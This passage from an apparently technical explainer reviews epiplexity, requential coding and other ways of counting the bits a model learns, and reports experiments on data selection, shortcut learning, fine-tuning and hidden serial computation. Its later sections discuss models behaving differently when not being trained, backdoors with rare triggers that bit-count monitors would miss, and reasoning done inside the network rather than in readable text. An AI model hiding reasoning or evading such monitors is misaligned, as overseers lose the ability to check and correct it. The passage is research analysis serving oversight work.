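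In a harder version of the task, the transformer had to predict a 32-cell row after four steps of rule 30 with up to five of the starting cells hidden. Each hidden cell leaves one bit that cannot be predicted, and the loss fell to exactly one bit per hidden cell. The compute needed to reach that loss grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the model were trying every combination of their values. Epiplexity also rose with each additional hidden cell, although hiding a cell barely lengthens the program that generates the data.

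Finzi and colleagues think epiplexity can probably exceed the length of the generating program by an arbitrarily large amount, but they have not proved it. Such a gap would explain why AlphaZero uses a network with tens of millions of weights to play chess, a game whose rules take only a few hundred bytes. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, but it would need an unrealistic amount of time. A player with less time needs to store more knowledge about positions and strategy, and AlphaZero can store it in its weights.

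The explainer *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)* makes the same argument about mathematics. A short program could list every theorem that the proof-checking language Lean accepts by generating all possible texts and checking each one. An observer without enough compute to do this would probably do better with a longer program that contains the most reusable pieces of mathematics. Both cases are still only arguments, because nobody has measured the epiplexity of chess strategy or of mathematics as a whole.

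### When more computing lowers epiplexity

For most data, Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to rise with computing power while time-bounded entropy falls, because more computing power allows larger models and more training. Under typical scaling laws for text, a tenfold increase in a small compute budget raises epiplexity by about 55%. Epiplexity eventually levels off if the data set stays the same size.

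They found an exception with rule 54. This time, the transformers had to predict a row of cells 64 steps ahead. Some predicted the final row directly. Others, which the researchers call looped models, first wrote out the row after every fourth step and used these rows to predict the final one, much as a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The intermediate rows counted towards both the time limit and the length of the code.

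At low budgets, the direct models gave the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity rose as the budget increased. Above a certain budget, the looped models gave the shorter code, and both the total code length and the epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Finzi and colleagues explain the rise by the patterns that rule 54 produces, often called gliders, which move along the row and change when they collide. A model that lacks the compute to simulate every step can still predict well if it learns the types of glider and what each kind of collision produces. The more of these it has learned, the better it predicts and the larger it gets. A model with enough compute to simulate every step needs only the rule itself, which is much shorter. This explanation fits the curves, but the researchers inferred it from code lengths and describe it only as likely. They also tested looped models, and only the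 version with 16 stages had an advantage over predicting the final row directly, while those with two, four or eight stages had none.

Finzi and colleagues use the same idea to define emergence, the appearance of large-scale patterns that are hard to foresee from simple local rules. Their definition compares two observers, one with much more computing time than the other. A system is emergent if, as it gets larger, the difference between the observers' epiplexities stays bounded for a single step but keeps growing for many steps, because the observer with less time needs an ever larger model by comparison. They believe that Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, meets this definition, but they have not proved it.

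The drop makes low epiplexity ambiguous. The data may be noise to the observer, simple enough for anyone to learn, or complicated for most observers but simple for one with enough compute to use the right method. Time-bounded entropy identifies the first case because it stays high. To separate the other two, we have to repeat the measurement with less compute and see whether epiplexity is higher. High epiplexity is also ambiguous, since the data may contain a great deal of structure or the observer may not yet have found a short rule.

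The total code length is easier to interpret because, under the formal definition, it never increases as the time limit rises. If epiplexity and the total fall together, as they did with the looped models, the observer has found a shorter explanation that is better overall, so the drop in epiplexity does not mean that it learned less.

A similar rise and fall appears in a study of self-play, in which one language model invents problems and another learns to solve them. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) reports that the amount of learnable information, estimated with prequential coding, increased and then decreased as the solving model got larger. The cause may differ from that in the rule 54 experiment. A larger language model probably knows more before it starts, which would leave less for it to learn from the same problems.

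In either case, a developer who measures a data set with a small model cannot assume that a larger model will extract at least as much structure from it. The ranking of two data sets by epiplexity can also change with the computing budget. Between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² steps, the source of the pi string has an epiplexity of 20,000 bits, four times that of a source whose best model always takes 5,000 bits. Above 10¹² steps, it has a tenth as much. Anyone comparing two data sets therefore has to state the computing budget and the type of model used.

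## Using epiplexity to compare and choose training data

Finzi and colleagues compared English text from web pages (OpenWebText), chess games (Lichess) and small images (CIFAR-5M), using transformers of up to 160 million weights and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. In all three, structure made up only a tiny fraction of the total information. The images contained the most information, but more than 99% of it was random detail, such as the exact brightness of each pixel.

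Each data set contains five billion tokens, as stated in the main text. The caption to these results incorrectly gives one billion. The appendix also gives five billion for all three data sets, and this figure fits the compute budget, since a network with 160 million weights needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train on five billion tokens and then encode five billion.

A token here is one character of text or chess notation, or one greyscale pixel. The comparison therefore sets five billion characters against five billion pixels, or about 4.9 million pictures. A different unit could change the gaps between the datasets or even their order. The transformer also processes each picture as one sequence of pixels, row by row, so it may miss structure that another type of network would find.

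Finzi and colleagues think the ranking helps explain why training on text gives models skills that carry over to robotics and theorem proving, while training on images usually doesn't. The explanation is plausible, but in this experiment they compared only three data sets and did not test how well the models transferred to other tasks.

### Extrapolating to a trillion tokens

For larger data sets, Finzi and colleagues calculated epiplexity from published scaling laws instead of training new models. For a network with N weights and D training tokens, the predicted loss is

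L(N, D) = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β.

E is the loss that would remain however large the network and the data set were, and the other constants depend on the type of data. For a network of fixed size, the first two terms stay the same throughout training, so only the last one contributes to the area above the final loss. With unlimited compute, the best choice is to train on as many tokens as the data set contains. For a data set of 𝒟 tokens, the epiplexity is then

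S = β/(1−β) · D₀^β · 𝒟^(1−β).

The table applies this formula to a trillion tokens, with the constants that Finzi and colleagues list and the results converted to bits.

| Data | β | D₀ (tokens) | Epiplexity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.285 | 1.49 billion | 90 billion |
| Images, 32 × 32 learned codes | 0.560 | 163 million | 14 billion |
| Video, learned codes | 0.718 | 179 million | 7.5 billion |
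| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 1.95 million | 5 billion |
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 2.66 million | 1.3 billion |

Finzi and colleagues used a compute budget of 10²⁵ operations, about what it took to train the language model Llama 3 70B. For text, their equations give an epiplexity of about 80 billion bits (10 gigabytes), roughly 3% of the total code length.

The learned codes come from a separate network that replaces small patches of an image with entries from a codebook. Finzi and colleagues suggest that this raises epiplexity by letting the model concentrate on what the image shows. The estimate leaves out what the separate network learned, so part of the difference in epiplexity between codes and pixels comes from this omission.

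These figures depend on several assumptions. The calculation treats a scaling law as the loss curve of one training run, although such laws describe the results of many runs of different lengths. For text, the best network under this budget would have about 1.4 trillion weights, far more than any network used to fit the law. The laws for images and video come from an older study that counted weights differently, so Finzi and colleagues converted them using an assumed network shape. The method also uses a form of prequential coding, which typically gives estimates several times larger than requential coding does. Errors of that size would not erase text's lead over raw pixels, but 90 billion bits is only a rough figure.

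### Forecasting which data will teach the most

Epiplexity would be more useful to developers if it could guide training. Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO) is an existing method that samples more from the sources of text on which the loss is falling fastest. In earlier experiments on networks with 1.3 billion weights, it outperformed ordinary sampling on downstream tasks. Finzi and colleagues found that its loss curves also implied higher epiplexity, which is encouraging. But favouring sources with fast-falling losses tends to enlarge the area under the loss curve anyway, so the higher epiplexity may not be why ADO works.

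Su and colleagues tested the connection more directly in August 2026. They trained a separate network with 124 million weights on each of the five largest domains of the Pile, a popular collection of training text. A domain is a single source, such as Wikipedia or GitHub. Epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks that the networks had not trained for. The overall size of the weights had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.01).

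There were only five data points, and the p-value was 0.05. General web text scored highest on both measures, while scientific papers and computer code scored lowest. Web text may have done best because it more closely resembles the tasks, which mostly test everyday English and general knowledge.

Su and colleagues then built EpiSelect, which chooses training data by forecasting how much each domain will add to epiplexity. It predicts the loss on domain m with a formula that allows for learning from other domains:

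L_m = ε_m + β_m · (Σₖ γ_mk · nₖ)^(−α_m).

Here nₖ is the number of tokens the network has seen from domain k, and γ_mk is how much each of those tokens counts towards learning domain m. The constant ε_m is the loss that more data would not remove. EpiSelect refits the formula to the observed losses every 1,000 steps. By the end of training, the formula's predictions were typically within about 2% of the real losses. Most domains had little effect on each other.

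The next step is to turn the forecast into a gain in epiplexity. If one more token lowers the current loss slightly, the gap between the original loss and the current loss grows by that amount for every token seen so far. The gain is therefore the number of tokens seen multiplied by the expected drop in loss. If the domains don't affect each other, this simplifies to

gain from domain k = αₖ · (Lₖ − εₖ),

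which is the learnable loss that remains, multiplied by a constant for how quickly it shrinks. A domain of pure noise has almost no gain because its loss is already close to εₖ.

EpiSelect picks each domain with a probability proportional to e^gain, then smooths the result over time and gives every domain a minimum share. Suppose two domains both have α = 0.3, but one has 1 nat (about 1.44 bits) of learnable loss left and the other has 0.1. Their gains are 0.3 and 0.03, so before smoothing EpiSelect picks the first domain only about 1.3 times as often as the second. Because it adjusts the mixture gently, we should not expect dramatic effects.

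### How much EpiSelect helps

Su and colleagues had planned to use the Pile for the main test, but a network trained only on the Pile's largest domain did better than one trained with ADO. They switched to the Common Pile, which has 30 domains of openly licensed and public-domain text, and limited the largest domains so that none would dominate. Each network trained on about 15.7 billion tokens. The table shows average accuracy on ten tasks, with the standard deviation over three runs.

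| Weights | Sampling by domain size | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 38.7 ± 0.5% | 39.4 ± 0.2% | 39.5 ± 0.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.2 ± 0.2% | 42.8 ± 0.2% | 43.3 ± 0.1% |

EpiSelect beat ordinary sampling by about one percentage point at both network sizes. Its lead over ADO was negligible for the small network and half a point for the large one, where it had the best or equal best score on nine of the ten tasks. On some tasks the networks were barely better than guessing. For example, the larger ones scored about 20% on a test with five options per question and 52–53% on one with two. The gain over ordinary sampling looks real but small, and with only two network sizes it's hard to say whether the lead over ADO would keep growing in larger networks.

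### Rewarding a model for writing learnable text

The same researchers also tried to generate high-epiplexity data from scratch, using a method called EpiGen. It starts with two copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 117 million weights. The generator copy writes a batch of text, and the learner copy trains on it. The generator's reward is how much this training lowers the learner's loss on the new batch and a sample of earlier ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the generator more likely to write text like the batches that earned above-average rewards. Neither copy receives any real text during this process.

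When Su and colleagues rewarded the generator for progress on the current batch alone, leaving out earlier batches, it drifted towards noise. When they rewarded it for text that was easy to predict, it repeated itself. Nearly half of its four-token sequences had already appeared in the same sample, compared with 3% in real text and under 1% with EpiGen. The epiplexity reward therefore avoided both noise and repetition, which should both have low epiplexity.

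The benefit to the learner is less clear. After further training on the GLUE language tests, EpiGen's learner averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But a learner trained on text from an unmodified generator reached 76.0, so rewarding epiplexity accounts for only 0.7 of the 2.8-point gain. Su and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is not specific to EpiGen and that the differences between the generators are small compared with the variation between runs.

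EpiGen's learner also became worse at predicting real text. Its perplexity on OpenWebText, a measure of how badly it predicts that text, rose from 24.7 to 27.4, compared with 26.6 for the learner with the unmodified generator. When both copies started from random weights, the method didn't improve the GLUE score.

### An independent test on 26 programs

In *PRECOCIAL* (October 2026), a separate group, Gu, Payani and Ellis, used a language model to write programs that generate artificial sequences of abstract symbols, such as nested brackets, sorted lists and the states of cellular automata. A small network trains on these sequences before any real text. The language model repeatedly rewrites the program, and the search keeps a new version only if the network then does at least as well on the real task.

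After the search, which did not use epiplexity, Gu and colleagues estimated it for 26 programs by training a fresh network with 690,000 weights on each program's output. They compared these estimates with the perplexity that networks reached on Wikipedia articles after training on the program's output and then on the articles. The table gives the averages for each group, with epiplexity in nats per token summed over the training steps.

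| Source of the programs | Number | Epiplexity | Perplexity on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published generators | 1 | 843 | 5.69 |
| Written by hand | 1 | 1,115 | 5.47 |
| Random changes to the first draft | 3 | 1,380 | 5.47 |
| Language model's first draft | 3 | 1,427 | 5.46 |
| Search for puzzle tasks | 12 | 1,456 | 5.34 |
| Search for Wikipedia, after round 5 | 3 | 1,579 | 5.30 |
| Search for Wikipedia, final | 3 | 1,505 | 5.28 |

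Across all 26 programs, higher epiplexity was associated with lower perplexity (Spearman rank correlation −0.64). The final loss on the artificial data did not predict perplexity (−0.08), so how much the network learned from the symbols mattered more than how predictable they were. But many of the programs are revisions of one another, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent programs would.

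Epiplexity ranked programs poorly within a single search. In two of the three Wikipedia searches, the program from round 5 had higher epiplexity than the final program, although the final programs reached slightly lower perplexity on average. The failure is mild because the average difference in perplexity was only about 0.01. But a developer choosing between two good data sets would face the same kind of comparison, so the measure seems better suited to rejecting poor sources than to choosing among good ones.

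Another result supports the idea that general structure is what transfers. Gu and colleagues ran a search in which a language model wrote programs for training networks to solve a block-stacking puzzle. When the language model saw no examples of the task, it wrote no rules about planning, but networks trained on its programs still solved 20% of the puzzles, compared with 22% when it saw examples. Finzi and colleagues cite a similar finding by other researchers that models trained on the most complex class of cellular automata did best on later tasks.

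*PRECOCIAL* used networks of at most 3.4 million weights, and the advantage of the optimised programs shrank as training on real text continued. Its results and those of EpiSelect make it likely that epiplexity carries some information about how useful data will be, but neither study tested it on anything close to a modern language model.

### Structure regardless of content

Epiplexity does not measure content, so an alignment researcher cannot use it to determine which behaviour a model will learn from the data, even when the choice is between truth and falsehood. For example, a data set might consist of statements, each followed by the symbol T if it is true or F if it is false. Swapping the two symbols throughout makes every label wrong, but a short instruction turns any model of the original data set into an equally good model of the swapped one, so the two data sets should have almost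 the same epiplexity.

The practical estimate has the same limitation. T and F are arbitrary symbols to a network with random weights, so we expect its loss to fall in the same way on both data sets. The loss curves therefore wouldn't show which network had learned to label statements correctly and which had learned to label them wrongly.

### When the simpler solution wins

Even carefully chosen data may not teach what the developer intended. The February 2025 position paper *You Are What You Eat* argues that learning can favor a simple, slightly wrong solution over a complicated one that fits the data perfectly. It bases this on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that describes how Bayesian learning works in models such as neural networks.

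A Bayesian learner spreads its belief over all possible settings of the weights and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the settings around u follow a shortcut, and those around v follow the intended rule. After n examples, the support for the shortcut is approximately

log-support(u) = −n · ℓ(u) − λ(u) · log n,

where ℓ(u) is its average loss and λ(u) measures its complexity. The same formula applies to v. The learner therefore prefers the shortcut as long as

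n / log n < (λ(v) − λ(u)) / (ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)).

Suppose the shortcut fails on one example in a thousand and incurs one extra nat of loss each time, so its average loss is 0.001 nats higher. If the intended rule's complexity is higher by 50, the right-hand side is 50,000, and the learner selects the shortcut until it has seen about 670,000 examples. If the shortcut fails on only one example in ten thousand, the learner selects it until it has seen nearly eight million. The intended rule is the best solution for the data in both cases, but below these dataset sizes the examples that show the difference are too rare to outweigh its extra complexity.

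*You Are What You Eat* suggests that human values may be like the complicated rule because they include many exceptions and subtle distinctions. A model could satisfy most of a long specification with a cruder rule. Compressing a trained model to run on a phone might make this worse, since compression usually gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

The formula describes Bayesian learning with large amounts of data, and ordinary training may not follow it. The paper cites one experiment in which training behaved similarly. Transformers learning a simple regression task first approached a general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. The simpler solution was the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful. Whether it harms alignment depends on whether the intended behaviour is more complex than the alternatives, which the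 paper argues but does not measure.

The paper also addresses the objection that trial and error has worked well enough so far. It replies that early steam engines also came from trial and error, but engineers needed thermodynamics to keep them safe at higher pressures. The analogy supports the need for a theory of how data shape models, but it doesn't show that epiplexity is the right starting point.

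Two-part codes involve a similar trade-off. With little data, the shortest code uses the shortcut and lists its mistakes, but with more data, describing the intended rule gives a shorter code. A data set written to teach a complicated rule could therefore have low epiplexity because the shortcut still gives the shortest code. If we added more data of the same kind, a sudden rise in epiplexity might show that the shortest code now used a more complex rule, but not that this rule was the intended one.

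### What a more useful measure would need

Developers usually apply alignment training to a model that has already learned a lot, so they would want to know what the new data add. In the cellular automaton experiments, Finzi and colleagues measured conditional epiplexity, the structure in one row given another. We could similarly condition on an existing model by starting the loss curve from that model's current weights instead of random ones. EpiGen's reward is a rough version of this, since its learner starts as a trained copy of GPT-2.

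Conditioning on a model would remove the symmetry between the true and false labels, because a trained model may already associate T with true statements. But a low conditional epiplexity could be misleading. A model that can tell true statements from false ones only has to learn to give the opposite answer from the swapped data, so the conditional epiplexity would be tiny even though the change in behaviour is as large as it could be. A low value also doesn't mean that the model already behaves the way the data would train it to, since a model can be good at predicting what an honest person would write without being honest itself.

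A measure for alignment would therefore have to compare particular rules. We could estimate the total number of bits needed to describe the intended rule and the data using that rule, then do the same for a suspected shortcut. The difference between the totals would show which rule the data support better, and by how much. It would also suggest how many more examples we need where the two rules disagree. This would require a network that follows each rule, or some other way to estimate the rule's complexity, and it would only cover shortcuts that somebody had already thought of. In reinforcement learning, we would also have to repeat the comparison during training, because the model's actions determine what data it sees next.

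## How many bits a trained model has learned

A network with 100 million weights stored as 32-bit numbers takes up 3.2 billion bits, both before and after training. Rounding the weights to 4 bits each cuts this to 400 million bits, but that figure still depends on the size of the network rather than on what it has learned.

### Coding a student instead of a file

Requential coding, which most of the epiplexity experiments used, describes a training run that ends with the network, so it doesn't need the file. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method in full. Prequential coding also describes a training run, but it has to transmit the exact training examples. Even if the network had already learned everything predictable about the data, prequential coding would still need bits for the random details of every new example. Requential coding saves these bits by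 transmitting a typical example instead of a particular one.

The method needs a sender, a receiver and two networks. The teacher learns from real data, and only the sender has it. The sender and the receiver each have a copy of the student, with the same starting weights, training procedure and random seed. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Both copies of the student generate the same long list of candidate batches, because they share a seed.
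2. The sender compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the candidates, and accepts one by a rule that makes it a random sample from the teacher.
3. The sender transmits the position of that batch in the list.
4. The receiver looks up the batch, and both copies of the student train on it.

At the end, the receiver has the trained student without ever having had the teacher or the real data.

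If the teacher and the student nearly agree, one of the first candidates will usually do, so the position is a small number and takes few bits. The average cost of a step is at most

KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits,

where Q gives the teacher's probabilities for a batch and P gives the student's. The KL divergence,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log₂(Q(x)/P(x)),

is the average number of extra bits we need if we encode samples from Q with a code designed for P. Adding up the costs of all the steps gives the code length of the student.

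Suppose a batch is 1,000 coin tosses, and the teacher expects 90% heads while the student expects 80%. The divergence is 53 bits, so the step takes at most about 70 bits to encode. Prequential coding would use about 522 bits for the same batch, because it also records which tosses were heads. For batches of a million tokens, the last two terms in the formula hardly matter.

A fully trained teacher would require many bits at first, since an untrained student's predictions differ from the teacher's on almost everything. Qiu and colleagues therefore train the teacher alongside the student and keep it slightly ahead. They smooth out noise with a moving average of the teacher's weights. From time to time they reset the teacher to the student's current state and train it on real data until it is ahead again. None of these steps adds to the bits the receiver needs.

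### How the code length changes with scale

Qiu and colleagues tested networks with 100 million weights on two collections of web text and one of images, training each student on two billion tokens. Each token took 10 to 100 times fewer bits than with prequential coding. All three students took fewer than 400 million bits, the size of a file that stores each weight in 4 bits. The prequential code was longer than the original file, which stores each weight in 32 bits.

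For language models trained on 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of computing power, the code used about one bit per weight. This figure fell as the models grew. Larger models needed fewer bits in total to reach a given loss, although the largest had around a hundred times as many weights as the smallest. Combining the predictions of up to eight networks also shortened the code needed to reach a single network's loss.

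The shorter code lengths of larger networks don't establish that those networks learn simpler functions, because the code length is only an upper bound on the student's Kolmogorov complexity, apart from the length of the training program. Decoding a larger student also takes more computing, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the improvement. They think a small network might compress further if a larger one helped to encode its training data.

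A short code also guarantees something about performance on new data. For a slightly smoothed version of the student, with high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + C · ln V + (Σ + √2) · √C.

Here V is the vocabulary size, Σ depends on how much the loss varies, and C is approximately the code length in bits times ln 2, divided by the number of training tokens. With 20 training tokens per weight and a vocabulary of about 50,000, a code of 4 bits per weight allows a gap of at least 2.0 nats between training and test loss. At 1 bit per weight, this minimum falls to about 0.64 nats, before adding the Σ term.

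On text split into single characters, the guaranteed test loss fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the models grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights with the same amount of data. When the data grew with the model, the allowed gap fell to 0.26 nats for the largest model. Qiu and colleagues point out that the gap would eventually vanish if the number of bits per weight kept falling in the same way, but their models had at most a billion weights.

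They also trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The guarantee was best after about one pass and then got worse, which they interpret as a prediction of overfitting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the code can only get longer as training continues, so the penalty for complexity would have risen even if the model had memorised nothing.

### What the count leaves out

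To measure an existing model, a developer has to use it as the teacher, and the code then gives the size of the student trained to imitate it, not of the model itself. Because the student learns only from samples of the teacher's output, it could easily miss a hidden behaviour that the teacher rarely shows.

Sending a student this way would take far too long, because the sender has to examine about 2^KL candidates at each step. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, each token needs 0.05 bits. A batch of half a million tokens then needs about 26,000 bits, and no computer could search through 2^26,000 candidates. Splitting the batch into blocks of 400 tokens would reduce the search to about a million candidates per block, but could add as many as 14 bits to the 20 that each block needs.

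We can calculate the length without sending anything. Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

The count also never falls when a model forgets. The bits that the student needed to learn something early in training stay in the total, even if later training erases what it learned. If a developer trained a model to unlearn how to make a weapon, the count would go up. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a code could take advantage of forgetting.

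### Two gaps in the cheaper estimate

The prequential estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which equals the difference between two code lengths. In the earlier example, encoding the data and the network together took about 23 million bits, and encoding the data given the network took about 20 million, so the estimate for the network is about 3 million bits.

Both figures are only upper bounds on the complexities they stand for, so their difference need not be an upper bound on the network's complexity. Suppose the final network missed some regularities in the data, so that the data's true complexity given the network is only 15 million bits. The network's complexity could then be as high as 8 million bits instead of 3 million.

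The other problem is that the subtraction relies on a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, which puts no limit on how long programs may run. Even if both figures were exact, the theorem would show only that a short program for the network exists. That program might take vastly longer to run than training did, and the theorem does not carry over to programs with a time limit.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a more precise statement for networks that classify inputs. They use the prequential regret, which is the same subtraction applied to the labels alone:

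regret = L_preq − L̂.

L_preq is the number of bits that prequential coding needs for the training labels, and L̂ is the number that the final network would need for the same labels. Their theorem states that, under a condition explained below,

average regret ≥ H(θ | X) − H(θ | X, Y),

where X stands for the training inputs, Y for their labels and θ for the final weights. The entropy H(θ | X) measures how uncertain the weights are to someone who knows the inputs, the training algorithm and the process that generates the labels, but not the labels themselves. H(θ | X, Y) is the uncertainty that remains once they know the labels too, because training uses random numbers. The difference is the number of bits of information that the labels provide about the weights.

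This is a much narrower quantity than the size of the model. The process that generates the labels includes any rule that connects inputs to labels, so someone who knows the process already knows what we want the network to learn. The bits in the theorem can only come from randomness in the labels. If every picture had just one possible label, the right-hand side would be zero, however much the network had learned. The theorem therefore does not close either gap in the estimate of a network's size.

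The condition is that the final network gives the true training labels at least as high a probability as we could give them by working backwards from its weights. Yang and colleagues expect this to hold when a network fits its training data closely without strongly memorising them, but they cannot check this directly.

They instead tested whether the regret correlates with the generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training data and on new data. In 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled pictures, the correlation was 0.92. Another measure of the information in the weights had correlations of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in accuracy. However, L_preq adds up losses on examples that the network has not yet trained on, and L̂ is the final loss on those same examples. The regret is therefore close to a generalisation gap by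 construction, so a high correlation is not surprising.

### When a shortcut stops being worth it

Prequential estimates may still be good enough to compare features of the data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used them to predict when a network will abandon a simple shortcut for a more complex rule. They assume that a learner picks the rule with the shortest two-part code. The learner should then switch when the number of training examples passes

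N = (extra bits to describe the complex rule) / (bits it saves per example).

If the complex rule takes 3,000 more bits and saves 0.3 bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

More data can also make a learner abandon the rule we want, because an even more complex rule might predict the training data better by using clues that are reliable only in that data. Marty and colleagues therefore predict that the learner uses the rule we want only when the amount of training data is within a certain range. With less data it uses the shortcut, and with more it uses the unreliable clues.

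The test used pictures of handwritten digits, and the network had to decide whether each digit was at least 5. The pictures came from two environments. Red meant a high digit in one and a low digit in the other.

In the first test, three-quarters of the pictures came from the same environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. Networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

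In the second test, the environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was right only 85% of the time. Each picture had a watermark, a column of black and white pixels from one of two sets of 50 patterns. A network that memorised the patterns could identify a picture's environment, and therefore what its colour meant. With a moderate number of examples, networks relied on shape. With many, they switched to the watermark and colour, a combination that would fail in a new environment.

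To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues trained separate networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and estimated the length of each rule from how quickly the network learned it. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across many versions of the task. The networks switched gradually, but the theory predicts a sudden change because the researchers only considered rules that use entirely separate features.

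The networks had only two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers knew every useful feature in advance because they had put it there. Still, the second test resembles a problem that worries alignment researchers, in which a model learns to recognise when it is being trained and behaves differently when it is not. If the theory holds for language models, more training data of the same kind could make this more likely, but nobody has tested that with this method.

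### How precisely the weights matter

Another way to count bits uses only the trained network and the loss at nearby weights, so the count could fall if the network forgets. It relies on the local learning coefficient, λ, which represented a rule's complexity in the earlier formula for when a Bayesian learner prefers a shortcut.

Consider all the settings of the weights near the trained network whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly as

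V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m is a whole number that matters much less than λ. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings within ε of the minimum form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can have any value, and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½. If all d weights of a model matter in the ordinary way, λ is d/2. In a neural network, many changes to the weights have little or no effect, so λ can be far smaller.

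A small λ means that a rough description of the weights is good enough. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, made this exact by proving that there is a two-part code for n examples whose length exceeds the ideal by about λ · log n. The ideal is a code based on the true probabilities of the data. The proof assumes that the examples are independent and that some setting of the weights matches those probabilities perfectly. A less formal argument says that the number of bits needed per weight should be about

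(λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

To test the connection, they took Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. As training went on, the estimated λ generally rose and the models needed finer rounding. Over selected ranges of training, a straight line fitted the relationship closely, with an R² of at least 0.98. The table-based method, by contrast, registered hardly any change in Pythia models during most of the period when they were learning fastest.

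The close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because both quantities rose during training and would have been correlated even without a direct connection. The size of the estimates is a bigger problem. Urdshals and colleagues obtained values of λ in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, and they call these values unrealistic. With λ at 500, the formula gives less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight for the largest model, while rounding requires at least one bit per weight. The estimates also change with the settings of the estimation procedure. They are therefore better suited to comparing stages of one model's training than to measuring how many bits it has learned.

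### Using bit counts to monitor training

A developer might use a bit count to notice when a stage of training adds more than it should. If fine-tuning a model to be more polite added far more bits than similar fine-tuning had before, the developer would have a reason to inspect the training data, even if the model passed its usual tests.

In the closest existing work, *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish teaching a model a new skill from eliciting one it already has. They take the prequential code length of the fine-tuning labels and subtract the number of bits the final model would need to encode the labels of the same number of new examples. This should exclude details the model has merely memorised, because they don't help with new examples. When the researchers shuffled the labels at random, the difference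 was close to zero.

In reported tests on language models with 1 to 14 billion weights, using arithmetic and reasoning tasks, fine-tuning a small set of weights began to do worse than fine-tuning the whole model once those weights had to absorb too many bits. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight when the model already had the skill, and more than 1 bit when it didn't. Teaching a model multiplication in advance made a later multiplication task look like elicitation of an existing skill and cut the information needed by a factor of 10 to 100.

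This could help a developer judge whether a model already has a dangerous skill, which someone with little data and computing power might then be able to bring out. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits from a single example are often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of the performance gap.

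The same results show why a low count isn't reassuring. An alarm that responds only to large counts would miss a stage of training that unlocks a dangerous skill with a few bits, and it would miss most backdoors. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule adds to the average improvement only in proportion to how often it applies. If a trigger phrase appears in one example in a million, and learning the backdoor saves 10 bits each time, the total saving over a million examples is about 10 bits. The random variation between two ordinary training runs could easily be larger.

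Their method also covers only supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data include the correct answers. Developers do much of their alignment training with reinforcement learning, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending the method to it would take further work. None of these studies planted an unwanted goal in a model to see whether the bit count would reveal it. Such a test would need many ordinary training runs to show how much the count varies when nothing is wrong.

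## Serial computation a language model can do without writing it down

A model that has learned few bits may still compute a lot when answering a question. Language models do part of this computing in their chain of thought, where people can read it, and the rest inside the network. Opaque serial depth is an attempt to measure how long the hidden part can be.

### Why long reasoning passes through the text

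A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it can combine the numbers for one token with those that the layer below produced for earlier tokens. Information therefore moves up through the layers and forward to later tokens, but never back down. In a network with 26 layers, a chain of steps can pass through at most 26 layers before the model chooses its next token.

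The model then feeds the new token into the first layer, so a result from the last layer can affect the first. A model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through its layers 1,000 times, and each pass can build on the ones before. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard maths problem.

A language model only needs to write out its work for problems that need many steps in sequence. Adding up a million numbers takes only 20 rounds if we add them in pairs, then add the totals in pairs, and so on. But complexity theorists widely believe that some problems have no such shortcut, even though an ordinary computer can solve them reasonably fast. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are uncertain. A transformer should struggle with large problems of this kind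 unless it can write down intermediate results. The theory describes what happens as problems grow, so we can't use it to work out the size at which a particular model has to start writing.

### Counting steps with circuits

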